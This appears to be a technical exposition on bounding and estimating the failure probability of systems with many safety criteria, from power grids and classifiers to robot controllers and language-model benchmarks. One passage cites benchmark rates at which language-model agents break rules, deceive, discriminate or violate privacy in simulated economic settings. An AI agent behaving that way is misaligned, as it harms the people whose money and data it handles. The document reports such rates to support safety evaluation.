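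A third method, directional sampling, did better than both on the polygon. It picks random lines through the origin and calculates the failure probability along each one exactly. With 100 lines it was accurate to about 15 digits, because the polygon is almost equally far from the origin in every direction. It did badly on 200 random problems with 20 to 500 inputs, where few lines come near a failure event. Its estimates were often below the probability of the most likely single failure event, in one case by a factor of more than 10³⁰. ALOE's estimates stayed close to the union bound, which was nearly exact in these problems because the events hardly overlapped.

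The main application was to electricity grids with randomly varying supply and demand. A grid fails if the phase difference between any two connected points exceeds a limit. The Polish grid in the test has 326 random inputs and 5,772 failure events, and a model of much of the European grid has 509 inputs and 7,936 events. With 10,000 draws per case, the results included:

| Grid and phase limit | Largest single probability | ALOE estimate | Union bound | Relative standard error |
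|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, π/4 | 3.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.7 × 10⁻²³ | 4.2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.24% |
| Polish, π/7 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.27% |
| European, π/2 | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| European, π/5 | 0.0018 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 | 0.35% |

The last row shows the largest gain because the simple bounds there differ by a factor of more than two. For the Polish grid, the simple bounds were already within about 20 percent of each other. In three other grids, a single failure event dominated so strongly that sampling was unnecessary.

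The zero in the third row is misleading. None of the 10,000 draws violated two limits, so every draw gave the union bound and the sample had no spread. Owen and colleagues calculate that overlaps too rare to appear in the sample could still lower the true probability by about 0.015 percent. The error is harmless here and overstates the probability of failure, whereas plain sampling that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero.

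The standard errors measure only sampling error. The grid model assumes linear power flow and normally distributed inputs, and a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ depends on the normal distribution holding almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

### Inexact probabilities and curved limit states

Suppose the draws are exact but the analyst has only an estimate qᵢ of each single probability pᵢ. If the estimates replace the true values throughout, the expected result weights each failing outcome by the average of qᵢ/pᵢ over the events it belongs to. So if every estimate is within 10 percent of the true value, the expected result is within 10 percent of μ. Taking more draws doesn't remove this error. In the data set, overestimating A by 20 percent and getting the others right raises the expected result from 680 to 732.

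The draws and checks can also be inexact. Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, prove a guarantee for volumes, which correspond to probabilities here. For n objects, the result is within a relative error of ε with probability at least 3/4 if the errors in the single volumes and in the draws are at most ε²/(47n) and the error in the shape of each object is at most ε²/(47n²). For four objects and a target of 10 percent, the guarantee requires volumes accurate to about 0.005 percent. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and they are much stricter than the calculation above requires when only the single probabilities have errors.

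Their algorithm also avoids checking every event at every draw by picking events at random until it finds one that contains the drawn point. This takes n/S tries on average, so the number of tries divided by n can be used in place of 1/S. According to *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024), the number of checks needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of objects, which here are the failure events. This helps most when there are many events and each check is slow.

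When limit states are curved, it is hard to compute the exact probability of each failure event or to draw exact samples from it. Wind force, for example, depends on the square of wind speed, so the limit states of a linear structure become quadratic surfaces instead of planes. Xian, Cheung and Su (2026), in *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations*, explain that one established method then needs line sampling, which searches along parallel lines for the point where each crosses the limit state, both for the single-event probabilities and for the draws. For their own problem, how the failure probability responds to a design change, the first-order values Φ(−βᵢ) are enough because they only set how often each event is sampled, and the weights correct for that choice. ALOE can also use any positive selection probabilities if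 its weights are adjusted, but the adjusted weights still contain the exact pᵢ.

If the analyst samples from tangent planes instead, ALOE gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of falling beyond at least one plane, not the system's failure probability. For the circle of radius 3 with four tangent planes, the average converges to 0.0054, while the true failure probability is 0.0111. Evaluating the actual limit-state functions at each draw and recording zero where the system doesn't fail removes false failures, but the estimate still misses failures on the safe side of every plane.

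One remedy is to move the planes inward until the regions beyond them cover the whole failure region. Four planes at distance 2.12 form a square inside the circle, so every failing input lies beyond at least one of them. Their probabilities sum to 0.068, and 1,000 draws then estimate the failure probability of 0.0111 with a standard error of at most 7 percent, compared with 30 percent for plain sampling. The analyst has to know that no failing input is missed, which is obvious for a circle but seldom for an engineering model.

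### Sampling around several design points

Owen and colleagues had first planned to draw from a mixture of normal distributions, each centered on one design point. If uᵢ* is the design point of event i and wᵢ is the share of draws centered on it, a draw u that makes the system fail records

φ(u) / Σᵢ wᵢ φ(u − uᵢ*),

where φ is the standard normal density in all the inputs. A draw that doesn't make the system fail records zero. The estimate is unbiased for curved limit states too, and it requires neither single probabilities nor draws from within a failure event.

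The drawback is a larger variance. With a single plane at distance 3, half of the draws land on the safe side, and 1,000 draws give a standard error of 5.8 percent, whereas ALOE would be exact. Owen and colleagues chose to sample within the events because this wastes no draws and keeps the largest weight to at most m times the smallest.

The approach can still be very efficient around a known design point. In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) applied it to a 56-bar truss with a failure probability of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. A million plain samples would most likely contain no failures, but a million draws centered on the design point gave a relative standard error of about 0.25 percent.

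Sampling around only some of the design points can underestimate the failure probability. Suppose a system fails if a single input exceeds 3 or falls below −3, and all the draws come from a distribution centered on 3. The chance that a draw falls below −3 is about one in a billion, so the estimate will be close to 0.00135, half the true value, and its standard error will look small. A mixture with a component at each of the two points corrects this, but only if the analyst has found both.

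### Surrogates for expensive limit states

Even a thousand draws are too many if each one requires hours of computation. In that case, analysts fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the limit-state function from a few evaluations. Kriging, a common choice, also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. In active learning, the analyst uses these to decide where to evaluate the real function next.

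For a system, one could fit a single surrogate to the minimum or maximum of all the limit-state functions, but this combined function has kinks that are hard to fit. Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning*, fit a separate surrogate to each limit state and repeat the following steps:

1. Estimate the system's failure probability from the surrogates by subset simulation, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.
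2. Among the simulated inputs, find those where the surrogates leave the most doubt about whether the system fails.
3. Group these inputs into clusters, which often correspond to different ways of failing, and take the most doubtful input from each.
4. At each chosen input, calculate how much each surrogate's uncertainty contributes to the uncertainty about the system. Evaluate only the limit state that contributes most, and update its surrogate.

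The procedure stops once the reliability index has changed very little in three successive rounds. The fourth step saves the most work, because a limit state can be uncertain at an input without affecting whether the system fails there. For example, a series system is already known to fail at that input if another criterion is clearly violated.

Moustapha and colleagues tested ordinary Kriging and a version with a more flexible polynomial trend. The table gives the median estimate of the failure probability, with the number of limit-state evaluations in brackets:

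| System | Reference value | Kriging | Polynomial version | Evaluations by earlier system methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four limit states, two inputs | 0.00448 | 0.00450 (37) | 0.00450 (27) | 61–63 |
| Roof truss, three limit states | 0.00342 | 0.00389 (43) | 0.00341 (51) | 114–125 |
| Seven transmission towers | 0.000510 | 0.000454 (281) | 0.000539 (327) | – |

In the roof truss, one limit state is about a hundred times as likely to fail as another of similar complexity. The polynomial version evaluated the more likely one 25 times and the other 13 times, including 9 initial evaluations of each. The towers form a mixed system with 40 inputs, and two pairs of towers back each other up. The method used most of its evaluations on the three towers without a backup. Computing the reference value took more than two million evaluations of the whole system.

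The accuracy is less impressive than the savings. Moustapha and colleagues report errors of at most 1.6 percent in the reliability index, but the failure probability from Kriging is 14 percent too high for the roof truss and 11 percent too low for the towers. Kriging had stopped too early, and they conclude that the method needs a more robust stopping rule.

Yeh found larger errors when a single surrogate represents a whole series system. In 198 runs, the surrogate left at least one way of failing unlearned, which Yeh defines as estimating its probability wrong by more than a factor of two. The surrogate underestimated the system's failure probability in all of these runs. In 181 of them the procedure reached its limit on evaluations, which at least signals a problem. In the other 17 the procedure met its stopping rule, although its estimate was only 38 to 89 percent of the true value. The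 method of searching for new inputs made a large difference. A gradient-based search left at least one way of failing unlearned in 59 of 60 runs on three test systems. Yeh recommends choosing new inputs from a random sample instead, and checking that the evaluations cover every way of failing.

Ditlevsen's bounds can provide such a check. One of Yeh's test systems has 20 inputs and four flat limit states at distances of 3, 3, 3.25 and 3.5, and its failure probability is 3,507 per million. A surrogate that missed one of the two nearest planes but learned the others would give about 2,160. The simple lower bound is the largest single-plane probability, 1,350, so it would not expose the error. Ditlevsen's lower bound of 3,507 would expose it, and calculating that bound takes only the four design points and the angles between the planes.

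## A learned system with many safety criteria as a series system

A learned system, such as an image classifier, a neural network that steers a car, or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. If violating any one of its safety criteria counts as failure, it is a series system, and all the bounds on the probability of a union apply to it. To use them, an analyst has to choose a distribution of inputs and, for each criterion, a limit-state function gᵢ.

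### A classifier, a controller and a language model

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest-scoring class. It fails if any rival class scores at least as high as the true class. Each rival j is therefore a separate criterion, with gⱼ equal to the true class's score minus the score of class j. The inputs are random disturbances of a given image. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) states the same condition with the signs reversed, so the classifier fails if the largest lead of any rival over the true class is zero or more. The scores change continuously with the pixel values, and so does each gⱼ.

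A controller has to meet its criteria at every moment. For a self-driving car, they might be:

- clearance: g₁ = distance to the nearest obstacle − 0.5 m
- speed: g₂ = speed limit − speed
- lane: g₃ = distance from the wheels to the lane marking, negative once they cross it

Each function is evaluated as its smallest value over the whole drive. A drive with values of 0.3 m, 4 km/h and −0.1 m is a failure because the third value is negative. Only the sign matters, so the functions can have different units. The inputs are everything that varies from drive to drive, such as the route, the weather, other drivers and sensor noise. These three functions are continuous in time, but a small change in the inputs can make them jump, for example if the car brakes in one case and not in the other.

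*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated robot arms in this way, with limits on contact force, tilt and other quantities. One criterion, that the arm must not touch itself, is only pass or fail. Its g is 0.5 if the arm passes and −0.5 if it fails.

For a language model, the inputs are prompts from a benchmark or from real use. A person or another model checks each response for several kinds of harm, and gᵢ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a violation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on aircraft emergencies, likewise counts an episode as safe only if the agent satisfies every safety constraint throughout.

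The first-order method (FORM) doesn't work for pass-or-fail criteria. A function that equals 1 on one side of the limit state and −1 on the other has no slope to guide the search for the design point. A more basic problem is that prompts have no natural coordinates in which they are normally distributed, so there is no distance by which to define the nearest failing point, even if a judge gives graded scores. The single and pair probabilities therefore have to be estimated by counting violations, and the bounds work just as well with these estimates.

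### A linear classifier under normal noise

The classifier is the one case in which the whole structural method can carry over exactly. Suppose the score of class k is wₖ·x + bₖ, where x is the input, wₖ is a vector of weights and bₖ is a constant. The input is a fixed image x₀ with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, so x = x₀ + σu, where u is standard normal. If t is the true class and mⱼ is its lead over class j without noise, then

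gⱼ = mⱼ − σ(wⱼ − wₜ)·u.

Rival j catches up when gⱼ ≤ 0, which is the same as

αⱼ·u ≥ βⱼ, with αⱼ = (wⱼ − wₜ)/‖wⱼ − wₜ‖ and βⱼ = mⱼ/(σ‖wⱼ − wₜ‖).

This is the region beyond a plane at distance βⱼ from the origin. The classifier's failure event is exactly the union of these regions, one for each rival, so FORM involves no approximation.

The correlation of two margins is αⱼ·αₖ. If the weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, then (wⱼ − wₜ)·(wₖ − wₜ) = wₜ·wₜ = 1, because the other terms are zero. Both differences have length √2, so the correlation is 1/2. It is still 1/2 if the vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as they have equal lengths and all make the same angle with each other. The true class has the same effect as the shared load on the two structural elements, whose margins also had a correlation of 1/2, because noise that lowers its score reduces every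 margin at once.

### From ten classes to ten thousand

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and noise of 0.1 per pixel. If the true class's score leads every other score by 0.707, all 999 reliability indices are 5. Each other class then has a 0.287 in a million probability of overtaking the true class. The simple bounds on the probability of an error are this value and the sum over all 999 classes, 286 per million, so they differ by a factor of 999. Since all the correlations are equal, the one-dimensional integral gives the exact probability, about 202 per million.

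The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of classes, using the best bounds that follow from the single and pair probabilities. All values are per million:

| Rival classes | Largest single probability | Bounds from pairs | Exact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 2.55–2.57 | 2.55 | 2.58 |
| 99 | 0.29 | 24.4–28.3 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| 999 | 0.29 | 75–285.5 | 202 | 286.4 |
| 9,999 | 0.29 | 96–2,858 | 1,173 | 2,866 |

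For 999 rivals, pair probabilities raise the lower bound from 0.29 to 75 per million with Dawson and Sankoff's formula, or to 50 with Ditlevsen's. Using the geometric upper limit on each pair probability, which requires no integration, still gives 37. The upper bound hardly changes, because the tree bound subtracts only 998 overlaps of 0.0008 per million each.

For this classifier, the plain sum is more useful than the best lower bound from pairs, because the sum is about 40 percent too high and the lower bound is 63 percent too low. The lower bound would be exact for a system with the same pair probabilities in which rivals always catch up three or four at a time, and the pair probabilities alone can't rule out such a system.

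The sum becomes a looser bound as the number of classes grows. It is 1 percent too high with 9 rival classes, 9 percent with 99, and almost two and a half times too high with 9,999. Ditlevsen's lower bound stops growing at 348 rivals, as it did after four bars of the steel truss.

In practice, rivals are rarely all equally close. If one has a reliability index of 3 and the other 998 have an index of 5, the individual probabilities bound the failure probability between 1,350 and 1,636 per million, so there is little need to calculate the joint probabilities of pairs.

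Nonlinear classifiers are much harder. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) studies a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 input pixels, using two layers of 20 neurons. The network's limit state consists of many flat pieces. To sample failures efficiently, the study searches for the most probable failing points one at a time, and finding the first 100 took a week. The total number of these points is huge, so a union of tangent planes would need far more planes than there are rival classes. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) develops analytical estimates of how often a network keeps its original answer when noise is added to the input, because plain sampling needs a large number of noisy inputs.

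### When the sum is far too high

The sum of the criteria's individual failure probabilities is the average number of violated criteria per run. Dividing it by the probability of any failure gives the average number of violated criteria per *failed* run, which is also the factor by which the union bound is too high. This factor is 1.6 in the invented data set and 1.4 for the classifier with 999 rivals. The union bound is a good approximation if failed runs usually violate only one criterion.

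Near-duplicate criteria break this condition. Twenty wordings of the same rule make the sum twenty times too high. A classifier has the same problem if many classes are almost identical, such as closely related dog breeds, because noise that lifts one above the true class tends to lift them all.

A common cause has a similar effect on otherwise unrelated criteria. Suppose a robot must meet twenty criteria. In 90 runs per million, its camera fails and it violates all twenty. It also violates each criterion alone in another 10 runs per million. Each criterion is then violated in 100 runs per million, and these probabilities sum to 2,000 per million, but the robot fails in only 90 + 20 × 10 = 290. This time, pair probabilities improve the upper bound instead. Any two criteria are violated together in 90 runs per million, and subtracting 19 of these overlaps from 2,000 gives an upper bound of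 290, which is exact. The best lower bound from pairs is only about 110.

Grouping the criteria gives a similar result without pair probabilities. The analyst treats each group as one criterion, whose limit-state function is the minimum of those in the group, measures how often the system violates at least one criterion in the group, and adds these frequencies across groups. The total is still an upper bound and never exceeds the sum over individual criteria. In the data set, 640 runs per million violate A, B or C, and 90 violate D, so the upper bound falls from 1,090 to 730. Grouping A with B and C with D gives 840, because the many runs that violate both A and C are still counted twice. The best groups contain criteria that the system tends to violate together, usually because the violations share a cause.

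Bounds are unnecessary if every run is checked against every criterion and failures are common enough to count. In that case, we can count the runs with any violation. Bounds are useful when different teams test different criteria in separate experiments, or when failures are so rare that their probabilities can only be estimated by a separate calculation for each criterion.

### A benchmark that reports both rates

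Fan and colleagues publish the rate of each violation as well as the rate of any violation, so their results show how the union bound performs on learned systems. They tested nine robot controllers on 18 kinds of kitchen task, with 50 simulated attempts at each. The criteria include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 mm on the movement of objects the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees on the tilt of an object it carries. Only criteria that make sense for a task apply to it, so tilting a bottle doesn't count as a violation if the task is to put it in a wine rack.

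The table gives the results for five of the controllers, in percent of all attempts. The sums are simple additions of the published rates:

| Controller | Most frequent violation | Any violation | Sum without nested criteria | Sum of all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 51.7 | 55.9 | 65.6 | 94.3 |
| π₀.₅ | 33.7 | 48.8 | 56.6 | 75.0 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 42.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| WorldDreamer | 43.3 | 51.1 | 66.0 | 90.2 |
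| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 49.9 | 60.2 | 80.2 |

Two of the force criteria are redundant. They limit the force between the arm and the furniture and between a held object and the furniture to 200 newtons, but a third criterion already applies that limit to any contact. Violating either one therefore means violating the third, so removing both tightens the union bound without changing how often at least one criterion is violated. For the nine controllers, the sum of the individual violation rates exceeds the actual rate of at least one violation by 54 to 77 percent with all the criteria, and by 16 to 29 percent without the two redundant ones.

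The rates also depend on where the limits lie. Averaged over the nine controllers, 51 percent of attempts violate at least one criterion. This drops to 23 percent with a force limit of 500 newtons and rises to 74 percent with a limit of 100 newtons. Adding task failure to the criteria also has a large effect. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completes 81.9 percent of tasks, more than any other controller, but only 44.2 percent without a violation.

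Evaluations of language models often give only a separate rate for each category. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports how often agents break rules, deceive, discriminate or violate privacy in simulated economic settings. For GPT-5.4 the rates are 3.5, 14.3, 1.0 and 33.0 percent. If all four refer to the same runs, the rate of any violation lies between 33.0 and 51.8 percent. For o3-mini the rates are 28.7, 28.1, 39.3 and 17.7 percent, which add up to more than 100, so the upper limit is 100 percent. GLM-5 has a narrower range, 41.7 to 51.4 percent, because privacy accounts for most of its violations.

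An overall defect rate may differ from the rate at which at least one criterion is violated. *SAGE* (2025) reports defect rates of 3.0 percent for misinformation, 14.1 percent for sexual content and 3.9 percent for violence, with an aggregate of 7.0 percent, which is the average of the three. Because the aggregate is lower than the rate for sexual content alone, it can't be the rate of at least one harm in conversations where all three are possible. It would be the right figure if each category made up a third of all conversations and each conversation could cause only the harm in its own category.

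### Dividing a risk budget

Engineers also use the union bound to divide a total acceptable risk, ξ, among the criteria, giving each a share γᵢ. If the shares add up to no more than ξ and P(Fᵢ) ≤ γᵢ for every criterion, the probability of at least one violation is at most ξ, however the failures depend on each other. Control engineers call a limit on the probability of violation a "chance constraint" and call dividing the total risk among the criteria "risk allocation". *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this reformulation to András Prékopa in 1999 and its use in control to Ono and Williams in 2008.

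*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) applies it to path planning under normally distributed disturbances. For a linear constraint, P(Fᵢ) ≤ γᵢ then requires the planned path to stay at least Φ⁻¹(1 − γᵢ) standard deviations from the limit, so in structural terms γᵢ sets a minimum reliability index.

Dividing the budget increases the required distance only modestly in this case. A single constraint with a budget of 100 per million needs a distance of 3.72 standard deviations. If 100 constraints share that budget equally, each gets 1 per million and needs 4.75 standard deviations, or 28 percent more. The increase is modest because the normal distribution has thin tails. A pass-or-fail criterion such as harmful text has no distance to increase, so a share 100 times smaller requires a violation rate 100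 times lower.

Dividing the risk budget unequally can let a robot pass closer to obstacles. Suppose a robot's position is uncertain by 10 cm and its plan has ten steps, only one of which passes close to a wall. With a total risk budget of 1,000 per million, equal shares of 100 require the robot to stay 37 cm from the wall. Giving the close step 991 and each of the others 1 reduces that distance to 31 cm. The other nine steps now require 48 cm, but they are already farther than that from the wall. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg let the controller choose the shares as it plans. Optimizing the shares together with the rule for reacting to disturbances is hard, so the controller picks from a set of rules calculated in advance.

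Any such division leaves part of the risk budget unused if violations overlap. A robot that has drifted into a wall at one step is probably still there at the next, and the union bound counts both violations. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes merging all the constraints into one instead, which corresponds to taking the smallest gᵢ. This is exact, but the merged constraint can lose the simple structure that made the separate ones easy to handle.

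*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses the same idea to extend a two-class result to L classes. It replaces the tolerated error probability ε with ε/(L − 1), so that each of the other L − 1 classes gets an equal share of ε.

### Controlling several risks of one model

Recent methods set separate limits on several risks of the same language model. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) passes each response through a series of filters in order of priority. The first might refuse to answer if a response looks unsafe, and the second might add a warning if the model seems uncertain. Only the first filter that catches a response acts on it. The method uses a set of example responses to choose each filter's threshold, so that the average loss from that filter's interventions stays within its limit.

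Since at most one filter acts on any response, the interventions are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up exactly. Ditlevsen's bounds are based on the same decomposition. An operator who budgets for these contributions instead of the single probabilities avoids counting overlaps more than once. In a test with two safety filters and one for uncertainty, Joshi and colleagues kept all three risks close to their targets. But if every intervention counts equally against a filter's budget, the budget limits how often the filter acts, not how often harmful responses get past all the filters.

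*CARE* (2026) uses separate controllers for the risks that a model summarizing medical documents will invent facts or leave out important ones. Each controller limits an average loss between 0 and 1. Adding the two limits gives a limit on the average total loss, but not always on the probability of any error. If the loss is the share of wrong statements in a summary, an average of 5 percent could mean that one in twenty summaries is entirely wrong or that every summary has one wrong statement in twenty. The union bound applies only if the loss is 1 for a summary with any error and 0 otherwise.

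A cascade sends each query to a small model first and passes it on to a larger one if the first answer seems unreliable. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that guarantees for the separate stages don't automatically control the risk of the whole. That also requires knowing how much each stage contributes to the error rate over *all* queries. If the small model answers 80 percent of the queries with an error rate of 1 percent and the large one answers the rest with an error rate of 5 percent, they contribute 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points. Each query gets its answer from only one stage, so the overall error rate is exactly the sum, 1.8 percent.

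### Criteria nobody listed

The upper bounds apply only to the criteria on the list. Suppose the analyst of the invented data set had missed criterion D. The single probabilities of the other three sum to 1,000 per million, and subtracting the overlaps of A with B and C gives an upper bound of 670. With D included, the system fails in 680 runs per million, which is above that bound. The lower bound from A, B and C, 560, remains valid because adding criteria can't make failure less likely. An analyst with an incomplete list can therefore use these bounds to show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

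Fan and colleagues acknowledge such gaps in their list of criteria. Their simulated kitchens contain no people, and detecting burns, spills or a robot that comes too close to someone would require additional signals. The score omits any criterion whose signal is unavailable instead of counting it as satisfied, so a safety rate can be high partly because few criteria were checked.

One partial remedy is a catch-all category for harms that don't fit elsewhere. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, "Other" has the highest average unsafe rate of the seven main categories. The rates range only from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, but leaving out "Other" would have hidden failures as frequent as those in any other category. A catch-all still depends on someone writing prompts that trigger the unexpected harm and on the judge recognizing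 it.

### One distribution of inputs

Every probability in these calculations also depends on the distribution of inputs. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) study a neural network that guides aircraft along taxiways. The network estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. Its overall accuracy is 88 percent if a tenth of the images are dark and 73 percent if half are.

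The mix of conditions also affects how often a system violates two criteria together. Suppose a system violates each of two criteria with a probability of 0.01 in bright light and 0.5 in the dark, independently in both cases, and 2 percent of its runs take place in the dark. Overall, it violates each criterion with a probability of about 0.02 and both together with a probability of about 0.0051, which is 13 times what independence would give. Darkness is a common cause of both violations, and an analyst who tested only in bright light would find no dependence. The bounds may therefore be wrong if the single and pair probabilities come from different distributions of conditions.

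If the conditions are known but their proportions aren't, the analyst can calculate an upper bound for each condition and use the highest, which holds for any mix. Watson and colleagues do something similar for sequences of conditions. They build a separate model for each condition and derive a bound on the failure probability that holds for any order of the conditions.

A change in inputs can greatly increase a language model's failure rate. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tests 11 models on a base set of prompts and a set of attacks. The rate of privacy violations ranges from 0.8 to 22 percent on the base set and from 18 to 86 percent under attack. A bound calculated from the base set could not be relied on for users who attack the model.

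*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining risk of a robot or vehicle as its average failure rate over the scenarios it will meet, and warns that simulations may understate this risk because simulated scenarios differ from real ones. The paper suggests treating some inputs as random, such as the weather, which doesn't react to the system. For inputs that do react to it, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures, the paper recommends assuming the worst case within reasonable limits. The single and pair probabilities then describe only the random inputs, and the analyst has to recalculate them for each worst case considered.

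## Certifying a bound from a finite number of test runs

The calculations so far took the single and pair probabilities as given. In practice, analysts estimate them from a limited number of test runs, and a system that passes every run may still fail later. Analysts can therefore certify a bound only at a stated confidence level. A 95 percent upper limit comes from a procedure that sets the limit too low in at most 5 percent of repeated sets of test runs, whatever the true failure probability.

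### An exact limit from counted failures

If n independent runs each fail with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. If a test produces x failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, from 1934, is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is exactly 5 percent. At any larger p, that probability is lower.

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the failure probability solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Certifying a failure probability of at most 0.001 therefore takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, adds √(ln 20/(2n)) to the observed failure rate and would need 1.5 million runs without a failure to certify the same bound. Its margin allows for the random variation of an event with probability 1/2, which is far more than a rare failure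 has.

Requiring zero failures keeps the test short but rejects many good systems. The table shows how many runs it takes to certify 0.001 if the plan allows some failures, and how often a system with a true failure probability of 0.0005 would pass:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 22 | 31,400 | 95% |

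### Dividing the error budget

A bound that combines several estimates is valid if all their confidence limits hold. The union bound also caps the chance that any of these limits is wrong. If ten limits each have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5 percent.

The invented data set shows what this costs. Suppose its million runs are a sample, so that the counts are estimates. The union bound then needs four upper limits. Hunter's tree bound needs four upper limits for the single probabilities and lower limits for all six pairs, because the analyst chooses the best tree after seeing the data. Dividing 5 percent equally among the limits gives, per million:

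| Method | Counts taken as exact | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count the runs with any violation | 680 | 724 |
| Hunter's tree | 710 | 965 |
| Union bound | 1,090 | 1,243 |

Finite sampling weakens the tree bound most, because the bound combines seven estimates and the certificate must allow for all seven being wrong in the unfavorable direction. The direct count has only one margin of error.

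The higher confidence level for each estimate accounts for a small part of the testing required. In a test without failures, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 20 criteria and all 190 of their pairs, each limit gets δ = 0.05/210, which raises the 3 in the formula 3/n to 8.3. Dividing the acceptable *risk* adds many more runs, because a limit 20 times lower takes 20 times as many.

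### Two test plans for twenty criteria

Suppose a system has 20 safety criteria, and its developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of any violation is at most 0.001. In the first plan, the developer scores every run on all 20 criteria and counts a run as failed if it violates any of them. The developer then has a single binomial count, and 3,000 runs without a failure are enough.

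In the second plan, the developer tests each criterion on its own set of runs and gives each an equal share of both budgets. Each criterion must then have a failure probability of at most 0.00005, with a permitted error of 0.25 percent. Since ln 400 is about 6, each criterion needs about 6/0.00005, or 120,000, runs, which is 40 times as many as the whole first plan. Dividing the risk multiplies the number of runs by 20, and dividing the error budget doubles it again.

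Many of these runs are needed because of how the results are analyzed, not because the criteria are tested separately. If the 20 test sets are independent of each other, the chance that none of them contains a failure is at most exp(−n Σpᵢ), where n is the number of runs per criterion and pᵢ is the probability that a run fails criterion i. If these probabilities sum to more than 0.001, that chance is below 5 percent once n reaches 3,000. A developer who decides in advance to certify the system only if all 20 sets are free of failures therefore needs 3,000 runs per criterion. The argument bounds the sum of the probabilities, so it doesn't assume that failures on different criteria are independent in use.

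| Plan | Runs per criterion | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score every run on all criteria | – | 3,000 |
| Separate sets, one certificate for all | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Separate sets, equal shares | 120,000 | 2.4 million |

The first two plans each involve 60,000 checks, but the first gets 20 from each run. If the test sets aren't independent, for example because they reuse the same scenarios, 60,000 runs per criterion still suffice. A sum above 0.001 means that at least one criterion has a probability above 0.00005, and the chance of seeing no failures in that criterion's 60,000 runs is less than 5 percent.

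Developers should therefore observe the union directly wherever they can. Sometimes they can't:

- Benchmarks for different harms often use different prompts, and nobody scores each response for every harm.
- A rare-event sampler aimed at one criterion draws mostly inputs that violate it, so a plain count of its draws doesn't estimate how often the system fails in use.
- Suppliers may test their own components and disclose only the results.

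The second obstacle disappears if the analyst knows the exact probability of failure under each criterion and can check each draw against every criterion. In ALOE, the method for sampling a union, each draw then gives a value between μ̄/m and μ̄, where μ̄ is the sum of the m individual probabilities. With 20 criteria and 3,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit that exceeds the estimate by 2.1 percent of μ̄, however rare the failures are.

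### Exact limits from separate tests

The single certificate for all 20 test sets is an example of a more general method that Robert Buehler introduced in 1957. Before testing, the analyst ranks all possible results from worst to best, for instance by the system reliability they suggest. After testing, the analyst considers every combination of component reliabilities that would have more than a δ probability of producing a result at least as good as the observed one. The Buehler limit is the lowest system reliability among these combinations.

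The limit can exceed the true reliability only if the true combination is not among those considered. In that case, the observed result belongs to a group of best results whose total probability is at most δ. The limit therefore exceeds the true reliability with probability at most δ, even in small samples.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Zhaohui Li, 2026) gives an example with two components in series. One passes all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90 percent confidence, dividing the error budget equally between the components gives lower bounds of 0.607 and 0.688 on their reliabilities, and multiplying these gives a lower bound of 0.417 for the system. The Buehler limit is 0.681, the same as if the whole system had passed all of six tests. If the component reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the chance of passing all 14 component tests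 is r₁⁶r₂⁸, which is at most (r₁r₂)⁶, so it is below 10 percent whenever the system reliability r₁r₂ is below 0.681.

The product r₁r₂ assumes that the components fail independently in use. Without that assumption, the system reliability could be as low as r₁ + r₂ − 1, and the same test results give a limit of 0.679. Dividing the error budget lowers the limit substantially here, while dropping independence barely changes it.

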